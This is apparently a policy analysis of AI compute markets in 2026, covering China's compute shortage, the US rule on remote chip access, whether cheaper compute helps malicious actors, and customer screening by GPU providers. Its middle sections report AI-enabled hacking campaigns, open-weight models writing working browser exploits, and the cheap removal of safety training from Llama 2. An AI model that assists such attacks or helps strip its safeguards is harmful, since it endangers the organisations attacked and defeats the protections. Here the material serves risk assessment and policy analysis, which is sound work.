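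China still had both a surplus and a shortage of compute in 2026. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that demand from AI agents was outgrowing the supply of advanced chips while some lower-grade capacity sat unused. The reasons were incompatible software and poor matching of customers to machines, much as they had been two years earlier. In late November an executive at a Shanghai network company called the coexistence of surplus and shortage "the real problem" in *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026).

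H100 rents around Beijing rose 48 percent between June and November. The brokers who published those figures were recommending shares in companies that rent out compute, but the rise fits the shortage elsewhere that autumn. It also suggests that the unused lower-grade chips were a poor substitute, since customers would otherwise have switched to them.

China is still building data centers. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that China's AI investment will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), or 15 to 20 percent of the US level. Some of China's idle sites already have buildings and power, so they could become useful quickly if they got better chips.

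### How Chinese labs rented compute abroad

US export controls originally covered the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could still use Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet. Stanciuc (2026) describes this as legal in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The US Commerce Department began examining the practice in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

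By then Chinese companies were renting foreign compute on a large scale. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that their remote use equals about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. At 40 percent utilization, a million H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days, but the rented chips are spread over many sites and customers.

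Rented foreign compute makes up an estimated 23 percent of China's total compute in 2026, according to an Institute for Progress figure cited in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). About two-thirds of this rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The true share is uncertain because some tenants are unknown, and it would be 63 percent if all of them were Chinese.

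The foreign share, 23 percent, matters disproportionately for training because the chips abroad are better. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100. To replace a million H100s, Chinese companies would need between 2.2 and 4 million of these chips. The Chinese factories that could make them are also busy making chips for phones and cars.

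### The US rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, says the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, to get a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies anywhere in the world and covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents, as well as companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

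Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

H100 score = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is about 330 for the faster B200. It applies to all the Chinese customers of a data center together.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier labs. At 40 percent utilization, it delivers 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. With DeepSeek's efficiency, it could repeat the V3 training run in about five months. The rule therefore allows a Chinese company to train a model that would have been close to the frontier in 2024, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take more than ten years on this cluster.

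A lab that rented just under the limit at several sites might still exceed it. The rule counts data centers as one if operators have linked them to share work, and joining them for a single training run might count as linking them. Even if it did not, spreading the run across sites would make it less efficient.

The license deadline for data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit is February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Those that miss it "face future export restrictions." That threat should work well on a growing cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips. It is weaker against the kind of owner a glut would produce, one that plans to run its old chips until they wear out.

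The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center loses its American tenants and wants to replace them with Chinese ones, it may need a license even though the chips never move. It is less certain how far the US can enforce this against chips it has already allowed to be exported. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The bureau is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

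Nvidia started to limit overseas rentals of its chips to Chinese customers before the government did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on November 9 that Nvidia required at least 51 percent of its overseas cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese. On November 23, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its list of companies that need a license for American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying compute to Chinese customers.

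### What the labs stand to lose

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If release time depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute was abroad, well above the estimated 23 percent for China as a whole. Such a high share would not be surprising for a young company without its own data centers.

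Moonshot might not lose its foreign compute entirely. Some foreign data centers may get licenses, and Moonshot could keep using small clusters below the limit. It could also buy more capacity in China, where it would compete with every other lab that had lost its foreign servers.

Z.ai's difficulties are harder to attribute to the rule. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. A source blamed this partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The new restrictions could push the release into 2027. In the same week, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets the model match others three to four times its size. If so, a lab that loses compute can make up for some of the loss with better methods.

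A surplus of compute abroad does little to help buyers inside China, judging by gray-market prices. In late November, B300s were getting cheaper to rent, but a B300 server in Shenzhen cost up to $3.4 million on the gray market, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If the server has the usual eight GPUs, that money would rent it for almost seven years at Stan's open-market price of $7.19 per GPU-hour. If GPUs could move freely across the border, traders would close that gap within weeks.

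Washington might still decide to let an American surplus through. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares two policies by how many times more compute the US would have than Chinese firms could use:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through US hyperscalers | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
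| The US strictly enforces its chip controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium Group expects something in between. Hyperscalers with empty data centers would have a strong reason to argue for the first policy and could present it as safer than smuggling because they can see who their customers are. The rule could also become a bargaining chip, since the trade truce between the US and China expires on January 10, 2027.

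### Where the displaced capacity goes

When a data center loses its Chinese tenants, its operator needs new ones. Ronit Jain, who runs the compute exchange Liquid Compute, said that cloud companies in Asia with Chinese customers "have excess capacity" and were trying to rent it to Americans. The chips don't have to move, because American developers can use chips in Malaysia over the internet to train models, just as Chinese developers could.

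Jain did not name any sellers or buyers, and his company earns money by matching the two. His index shows a modest fall in the B300's price, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, but the price a year earlier was $4.55. The Information described an overhang of unsold servers in the same weeks, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from other causes. New orders for B300s were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus.

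The displaced capacity, two-thirds of a million H100s, is enough for 20 clusters that could each complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. That is a lot for a newcomer, but it is only about 4 percent of the number of AI chips that JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026. Rents might dip while the Asian data centers look for tenants, but the displaced capacity is a small share of the market, so the rule alone is unlikely to keep them down for long.

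American companies are in the best position to take over. The rule requires new licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the US. Garcia Herrero reports that US private equity firms own four of the ten largest data center operators in Southeast Asia and were considering selling all four. Hyperscalers would be likely buyers.

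### Other governments

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the US in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). A glut of compute could help governments elsewhere that want their own capacity, but how they can use it depends on US export rules as well as money.

The Gulf states have the most to spend. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, these states offer cheap energy and capital to attract AI developers, and the think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the US keep building partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries still need American licenses for advanced chips, so they could not ship a bankrupt neocloud's GPUs home without one. Renting a cluster where it stands would be simpler. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did this in 2023, when it trained its Falcon 180B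 model on up to 4,096 GPUs in Amazon's cloud.

The November rule makes it harder for Southeast Asian governments to buy surplus chips, even from a data center in their own country, because it covers transfers within the five named countries. A Malaysian public laboratory could still rent compute, but it could buy a used cluster in Johor only if the seller got a license. An American company could take over the same cluster without one.

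Most European governments face no such barrier. Europe's EuroHPC program already pools public supercomputers, and researchers have trained several models on national machines. The table lists four models from public institutions or public supercomputers. Each model's compute is calculated from its size and the amount of its training text. The last column shows what that compute would cost on H100s at the late November 2026 price of $2.95 per GPU-hour.

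| Model | Where the compute came from | Training compute | Rent at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | French public supercomputer | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.8 million |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Amazon's cloud, for Abu Dhabi | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $8 million |
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Japanese public supercomputer | 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP | $0.1 million |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $13 million |

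Some newer public models may have used more compute than Apertus, which would need another 16-fold increase to reach 10^26 FLOP. At these prices, renting the compute for a final training run of that size would cost $207 million. Many national budgets could cover that, so the rent for a final run is not what keeps a rich government from training a larger model.

Governments may have goals that don't require matching OpenAI. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, for example, wanted a fully open model that handles many languages. A public supercomputer also has to serve climate scientists and physicists, so AI researchers can rarely book the whole machine for months. Cheap rented clusters would let a government add capacity for one project without taking the supercomputer away from its other users.

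Timing is a harder problem, because a government that needs a year to approve a budget and another to choose a supplier would have missed the last period of cheap H100 contracts. Such a government would also need a team ready to use the GPUs from the first day, which many of China's local governments did not have when they built their data centers.

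## Whether the cost of compute is what stops small and malicious actors

The price of compute is not the main obstacle for most malicious actors, because they do not have to train a model. They can pay for a commercial one or download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier. Cheaper compute would help them more with running and adapting existing models, especially for hacking. It would help much less with biological weapons, where the hardest part is the laboratory work.

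The worry about cheap compute comes from a simple argument:

- Dangerous capabilities come from expensive training runs.
- The expense keeps most actors from getting those capabilities.
- If compute became cheap, many more actors would therefore get them.

Pilz and colleagues defend a version of this view. They expect the largest investors to be the first to encounter capabilities such as designing biological weapons, because these probably require high performance. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach the same capabilities (the "access effect"), which makes accidents and misuse more likely. But they also note that a developer can release its model's parameters, an irreversible step that lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it.

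### Biology models that cost little to train

Some models that worry biosecurity experts were never expensive to train. They learn from proteins or DNA instead of text and take far less compute than leading language models. The table shows what the compute for three of them would cost on H100s at the late November 2026 price of $2.95 per GPU-hour. The figure for AlphaFold 2 assumes its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed.

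| Model | Purpose | Training compute | Rent at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts the shapes of proteins | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | $6,000 |
| ESM3 (2024) | Designs proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.2 million |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Analyzes and writes DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million |

Even Evo 2 used about 1/45 as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP run. At the 2023 peak price of $8 per GPU-hour, training it would have cost about $12.5 million, so a rich individual could have paid for it at any point in the last four years.

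Each of these models only predicts or proposes a molecule. The user still has to know what to ask for, then make the molecule and test it. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, partly to prevent misuse. Anyone can download AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2, so the cost of training them doesn't keep anyone from using them.

### Using a model that someone else trained

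In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and had broken into a few of them. The consultancy Booz Allen, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), calls this the first large spying campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. The hackers needed only Claude accounts and did not have to train a model. Anthropic closed the accounts when it noticed the attacks, and the risk of losing access in this way is the main drawback of a commercial model for a criminal.

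Developers can't cut off someone who misuses an open-weight model by closing their account. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that users can remove the model's safeguards and run it on private machines where nobody can monitor them. The remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters.

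Researchers usually measure this gap in months. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between its release and the first time a public closed model had scored as high on a combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

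Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model about half a year behind on hacking. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a longer lag on those with private questions.

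| What the tests measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, models of mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Various skills, public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various skills, private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

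The private tests are probably the fairest, since developers can't tune models to questions they have never seen. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that labs have finished but not released. For hacking, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the open-weight models AISI tested in 2026 had only caught up with closed models from before April, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

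In the earlier example of three developers, halving the rent let the middle one match the richest one's current model after 11 months instead of 15. An open-weight release usually provides the same ability sooner, even if it lags closed models by ten months, and it does so for everyone, including people with no training budget. Cheaper compute would shorten that lag only if open-weight developers gained more from it than closed ones.

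Running a very large open-weight model takes powerful hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. They fit in the memory of one server with eight B300s, which rented for about $87 an hour in late November, or $14,600 a week. An individual could afford a few days. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year.

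Stealing a model is another way to avoid the cost of training one. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Stealing a leading lab's model today would be much harder, and the thieves would most likely work for a state. Companies may also copy part of a model's ability by distillation. Forkast reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Distillation reduces the need for compute but doesn't remove it, because the company still has to train a model.

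### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before releasing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown as a side effect of general training on code. The company traced this to security material in two stages of training and removed it from both, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

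Moonshot then compared two versions of the model on a test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 percent. K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data therefore reduced the gain since K3 by about a sixth. Most of the ability seems to come from programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product.

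Moonshot argues that releasing K3.1 Pro does not extend what hackers can do, because it is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This holds only if the people with access to the closed models used those months to fix security flaws. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example in checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

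### Staff, secrecy and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

Halving the price of compute would not ease a malicious group's other obstacles to training a frontier model. The group would have to recruit engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together and who are willing to help or can be deceived about the project. It would need good training data, including data on the dangerous subject it wants the model to learn, which other developers deliberately leave out or nobody has published. It would also have to hide its purpose from the company renting it 32,500 H100s for three months.

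The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suggests that money is not the main barrier. In the early 1990s the cult had thousands of members, and some estimates put its assets as high as $1 billion. A trained virologist led its biological program, and the police were slow to investigate because the cult was a registered religion. Yet its several attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax killed no one, as far as investigators could tell. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals.

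Aum did more harm with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its nerve gas attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members and concluded in 2011 that the group had found chemical weapons easier to make.

With $1 billion, Aum could have rented the compute for more than four 10^26 FLOP training runs at late November 2026 prices. Cheaper compute would change very little for a group like that. Advice from a capable AI model might have changed more, since some of Aum's failures came from ignorance and the model might have pointed out the mistakes. The cult could have gotten that advice through a subscription or a download, but it would still have needed people who could carry it out.

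### Trials with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and leading commercial models with some of their safety filters turned off, while the other could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

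AI made no clear difference to how many people finished. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

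The models often gave wrong answers when a task required an exact design. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

It is not clear that more compute would have helped. Participants with access to AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which costs very little. In the one task with enough successes to check, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

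A computer-based trial had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with AI and some without. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Almost 90 percent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

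Together, the trials suggest that AI gives beginners much of an expert's knowledge but little of an expert's practical skill. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people may get more out of them with practice. Both trials used models from 2025, and a new laboratory trial with today's much better models might find a larger effect. A larger effect would mean that access to models is more dangerous, but the participants in both trials used existing models, so nobody had to train a new one to help them.

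### Hacking without a laboratory

Hackers face fewer physical obstacles because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. AISI tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. According to TechInformed, the larger Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in British and American government tests a month later, but it was still well behind the best closed models.

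Epoch AI tried a more realistic target. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Anthropic notes that this used to require scarce expertise, but that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the model needed no human input and that the same approach failed against Chrome.

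Real cases are harder to interpret. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An open-source agent is software that directs a model, which can be either open-weight or commercial. Booz Allen mentions an attack that month by suspected Chinese actors on several government bodies in an Asian country, which may be the same one. If a state was behind the attacks, as Anthropic believed in the 2025 case, the attackers could probably afford the compute.

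### Cheap compute for running and adapting models

The best reply to all this is that attackers need compute for more than training. A group that has downloaded a model can run as many copies as it can pay for, and each copy can attack a different target. Ignoring its other expenses, an attack is worth attempting if

chance of success × money gained if it succeeds > cost of the attempt

AISI estimates that one full attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. If one in a hundred such attempts succeeded, each success would have to bring in at least $4,600 to cover the cost. If the cost of compute halved, $2,300 would be enough, and many more victims could yield that much. The same budget would also pay for twice as many attempts. Small criminal groups could then profit from attacking schools, clinics and small firms that nobody would have bothered with before.

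Cheap compute does have this effect, but halving GPU rent changes the cost of running models much less than other developments have. The same attempt cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Criminals also have expenses that do not depend on GPUs, such as laundering the money.

Defenders can also use cheap compute to look for flaws in their own software before attackers do. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious flaws that came to light in October 2026 and overworked the people who respond to them. Lambert sees that strain as a sign that the system is working. But the Firefox attacks worked because fixes take time to reach users, and more GPUs do little to shorten that delay.

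Adapting a model can be very cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 70B using one GPU and less than $200. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens about a particular subject would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,200 on H100s at late November prices. Halving the rental price would save $600, which would hardly affect who can do it.

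More ambitious changes cost much more, so a compute surplus could matter here. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 but far more compute for the later stages of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 also came from later training. A malicious group could try to do the same with an open-weight model, using tasks that reward the model for hacking. If the group used 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, renting the compute would cost about $8.3 million at late November prices, or $4.1 million if prices halved.

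Most of that work could run on the small, poorly connected clusters of GPUs that seem to become cheap first in a glut. The group would still need skilled people to design thousands of suitable tasks and a reliable way to score them. A state intelligence agency could do this much more easily than a criminal gang.

### Who is actually short of compute

The table compares what would probably hold back different actors if the price of renting compute halved. The last column assumes each actor could find a provider willing to rent to them.

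| Actor | Likely source of a model | Main obstacle | Effect of halving the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual seeking a biological weapon | Commercial or open-weight | Laboratory skill | Almost none |
| Rich group like Aum | Open-weight, perhaps adapted | Laboratory skill and secrecy | Small |
| Criminal hackers | Open-weight or commercial | Finding victims and collecting the money | More attacks for the same budget |
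| State without a leading AI lab | Open-weight, then adapted | Skilled staff | Moderate |
| State or lab cut off from the best chips | Its own | Compute | Large, if it can reach the surplus |

Compute is the binding limit mainly for actors that want a better model than any they can download and cannot or will not depend on an American company for one. Chinese labs are the clearest example, and US export rules stop them at least as much as price does. A government that wanted the newest hacking abilities for its own spies could be in the same position. For criminal hackers, compute limits how many attacks they can run more than whether they can attack at all.

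All of this depends on companies continuing to give away models close to the frontier. An investment bust could end that, because a lab short of money has a strong reason to charge for its best model. Governments could also restrict such releases. In either case, the cost of training would matter much more to anyone who wanted a model newer than those already public. The models already public would remain available, including Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking skills.

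## Customer screening when compute providers need buyers

A malicious group can rent GPUs only if a provider accepts it as a customer. In late 2026, American providers cannot legally serve customers on sanctions lists, but no general rule requires them to find out who owns a customer or what it plans to do. Providers mostly decide for themselves how much to check, and they lose more revenue by turning customers away when a data center is half empty. A surplus would probably weaken checks on small and medium-sized customers more than on those renting enough GPUs for a frontier-scale run.

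### What a provider can check

Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, has several levels. A provider can confirm a customer's identity, find out who owns or controls it, ask what it will use the compute for, and track how much compute it uses. A customer can pass one check and fail another. For example, a company's registration papers may be in order even though a sanctioned person owns it.

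*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US require compute providers to screen their largest customers, using banking rules as a model. A provider would collect a company's registration details and the names of its directors, identify everyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it, and check this information against government registries. The customer would describe its project, and the provider would look into anyone to whom the customer sublet compute.

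The provider would then watch for use that did not fit the description, such as signs of training by a customer that had asked for inference capacity. It would report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs might include an unclear source of funds or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

The scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Only a handful of models had used that much compute in 2023. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $41 million on H100s at late November 2026 prices. If compute got cheaper, more customers would cross the threshold.

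Egan and Heim also argue that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall a chip. A surplus that led owners to sell their old GPUs instead of renting them out would remove this advantage.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for providers, who would protect the models and data on their machines, record how much compute each customer used, verify what customers told them, and cut off those who broke the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some.

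Providers already have much of the information they would need to screen customers. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate total compute. But a provider cannot tell what data a customer is training on without access to the customer's code and files, so it could notice a large training run without knowing whether the model was learning to write software or to attack networks.

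### The US rule that stalled

On January 29, 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Each American provider and reseller would need a written program suited to its risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to check their customers.

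Providers would also have to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to training a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would count as knowing about such a deal if it was aware that one was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness from willful blindness.

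Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the proposal potentially burdensome in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, noting that its definition of a cloud service even included companies that translate domain names into internet addresses. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned that collecting personal information would make providers attractive targets for hackers. It also argued that the government should need a subpoena, court order or warrant to see customers' records (CDT 2024). ITIF, a think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the measures to be ineffective.

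The rule appears to have stalled after that. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the comment period ended on April 29, 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule, the one that dealt with AI training. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not final in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the document.

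California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, buying enough compute to train a very large model, and to ask about the customer's business purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The table summarizes what US law requires of compute providers in late 2026.

| Level of screening | What the provider learns | Legal position |
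|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who the customer is | No general duty to verify it, but serving sanctioned people or companies is illegal |
| Ownership | Who controls the customer | No general duty to ask, but companies that sanctioned people own by half or more are also off limits |
| Purpose | What the compute is for | No general duty to ask, but knowingly supporting certain foreign weapons programs is illegal |
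| Size of use | How much compute the customer uses, and for what type of work | No general duty to report it |

Sanctions law can punish even accidental violations, so a sensible provider at least checks customers' names against the government's lists. The November 2026 remote-access rule gives providers a reason to check ownership too. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A customer whose ultimate parent is in Britain or Brazil raises no issue under that rule, whatever it plans to train.

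### Why a surplus could weaken the checks

Screening takes staff time and loses a provider some customers. The staff time matters mainly for small orders. Spending $500 to screen a customer who wanted one server of eight H100s for a week would use up an eighth of the rent. For a 10^26 FLOP run at $207 million, even a $100,000 investigation would take only about 0.05% of the rent. The main expense of screening large customers is the rent a provider gives up when it refuses one.

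In a shortage, a provider loses little by turning away a doubtful customer. Suppose the customer wanted 32,500 H100s for 90 days at $2.95 per GPU-hour, and another customer rents them a week later at the same price. The provider loses a week's rent minus running costs of 50 cents per GPU-hour, or about $13 million. In a surplus, the rent might be only $1.40, and the cluster might sit empty for the whole 90 days. Refusing the customer would then cost about $63 million, almost five times as much, even though the rent is less than half as high.

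A provider that cared only about profit would refuse the customer if

chance of misuse × provider's loss if the misuse comes to light > profit lost by refusing

Suppose misuse by a customer would cost the provider $1 billion in fines, lawsuits and canceled contracts. In the shortage, the provider would refuse a customer if it thought the chance of misuse was above 1.3 percent. That threshold would rise to 6.3 percent in the surplus.

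The owners of a neocloud close to bankruptcy have less to lose. If its shares are worth only $100 million, they cannot lose more than that, however much harm the customer does. By the same formula, they would accept a 63 percent chance of misuse. Many managers would still refuse such a customer, out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but a glut would give them a strong financial reason not to screen customers closely.

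A surplus would help a questionable customer even if every provider screened customers as carefully as before, because the customer needs only one provider to accept. Suppose each provider with free capacity has a 10 percent chance of accepting the customer, and they decide independently. If five providers have free capacity, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If a surplus leaves 20 providers with free capacity, the chance rises to 88 percent.

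Providers could reduce this risk by telling each other whom they have refused and why. Egan and Heim recommend this, but note that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Providers may also be less willing to share this information when they are competing for the same few customers.

### Resellers and brokers

Resale puts another company between the provider and the person using the GPUs. SemiAnalysis counted brokers, platforms and aggregators as part of the GPU rental market in 2025, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. The AI startups that began reselling spare capacity in late 2026 add sellers whose main business isn't renting out GPUs.

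A cloud company may have thoroughly screened a startup that sublets GPUs and still know nothing about the subtenant. The startup probably has no staff to screen customers and no reputation as a provider to protect. It is also paying for GPUs it doesn't need, so it has a strong incentive to take the first offer.

The provider could forbid subletting or insist on approving each subtenant. It can replace a tenant who objects during a shortage, but in a surplus, a tenant who cannot sublet may stop paying and leave the provider with an unused cluster.

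Brokers could also improve screening. A marketplace that arranges hundreds of rentals could check each customer once for all its sellers, which would be cheaper than having every startup do its own checks. But a broker usually earns nothing from a deal that falls through, which weakens its incentive to screen customers.

### Neocloud practice during the shortage

If providers can be choosier in a shortage, their checks on customers should have become stricter between the surplus of 2024 and 2025 and the shortage of 2026. SemiAnalysis rated GPU clouds in both periods. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) wrote in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* in March 2025 that the exuberance in the rental market had "cooled off". By the third edition of the ratings, in September 2026, hardly any GPUs were available to rent.

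But these ratings measure how well a cloud serves its customers, and none of the second edition's ten criteria (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) has customer vetting in its name. A provider could accept anyone with a credit card and still earn a top score. The ratings therefore cannot show whether screening became stricter, so this step of the argument rests on reasoning about incentives.

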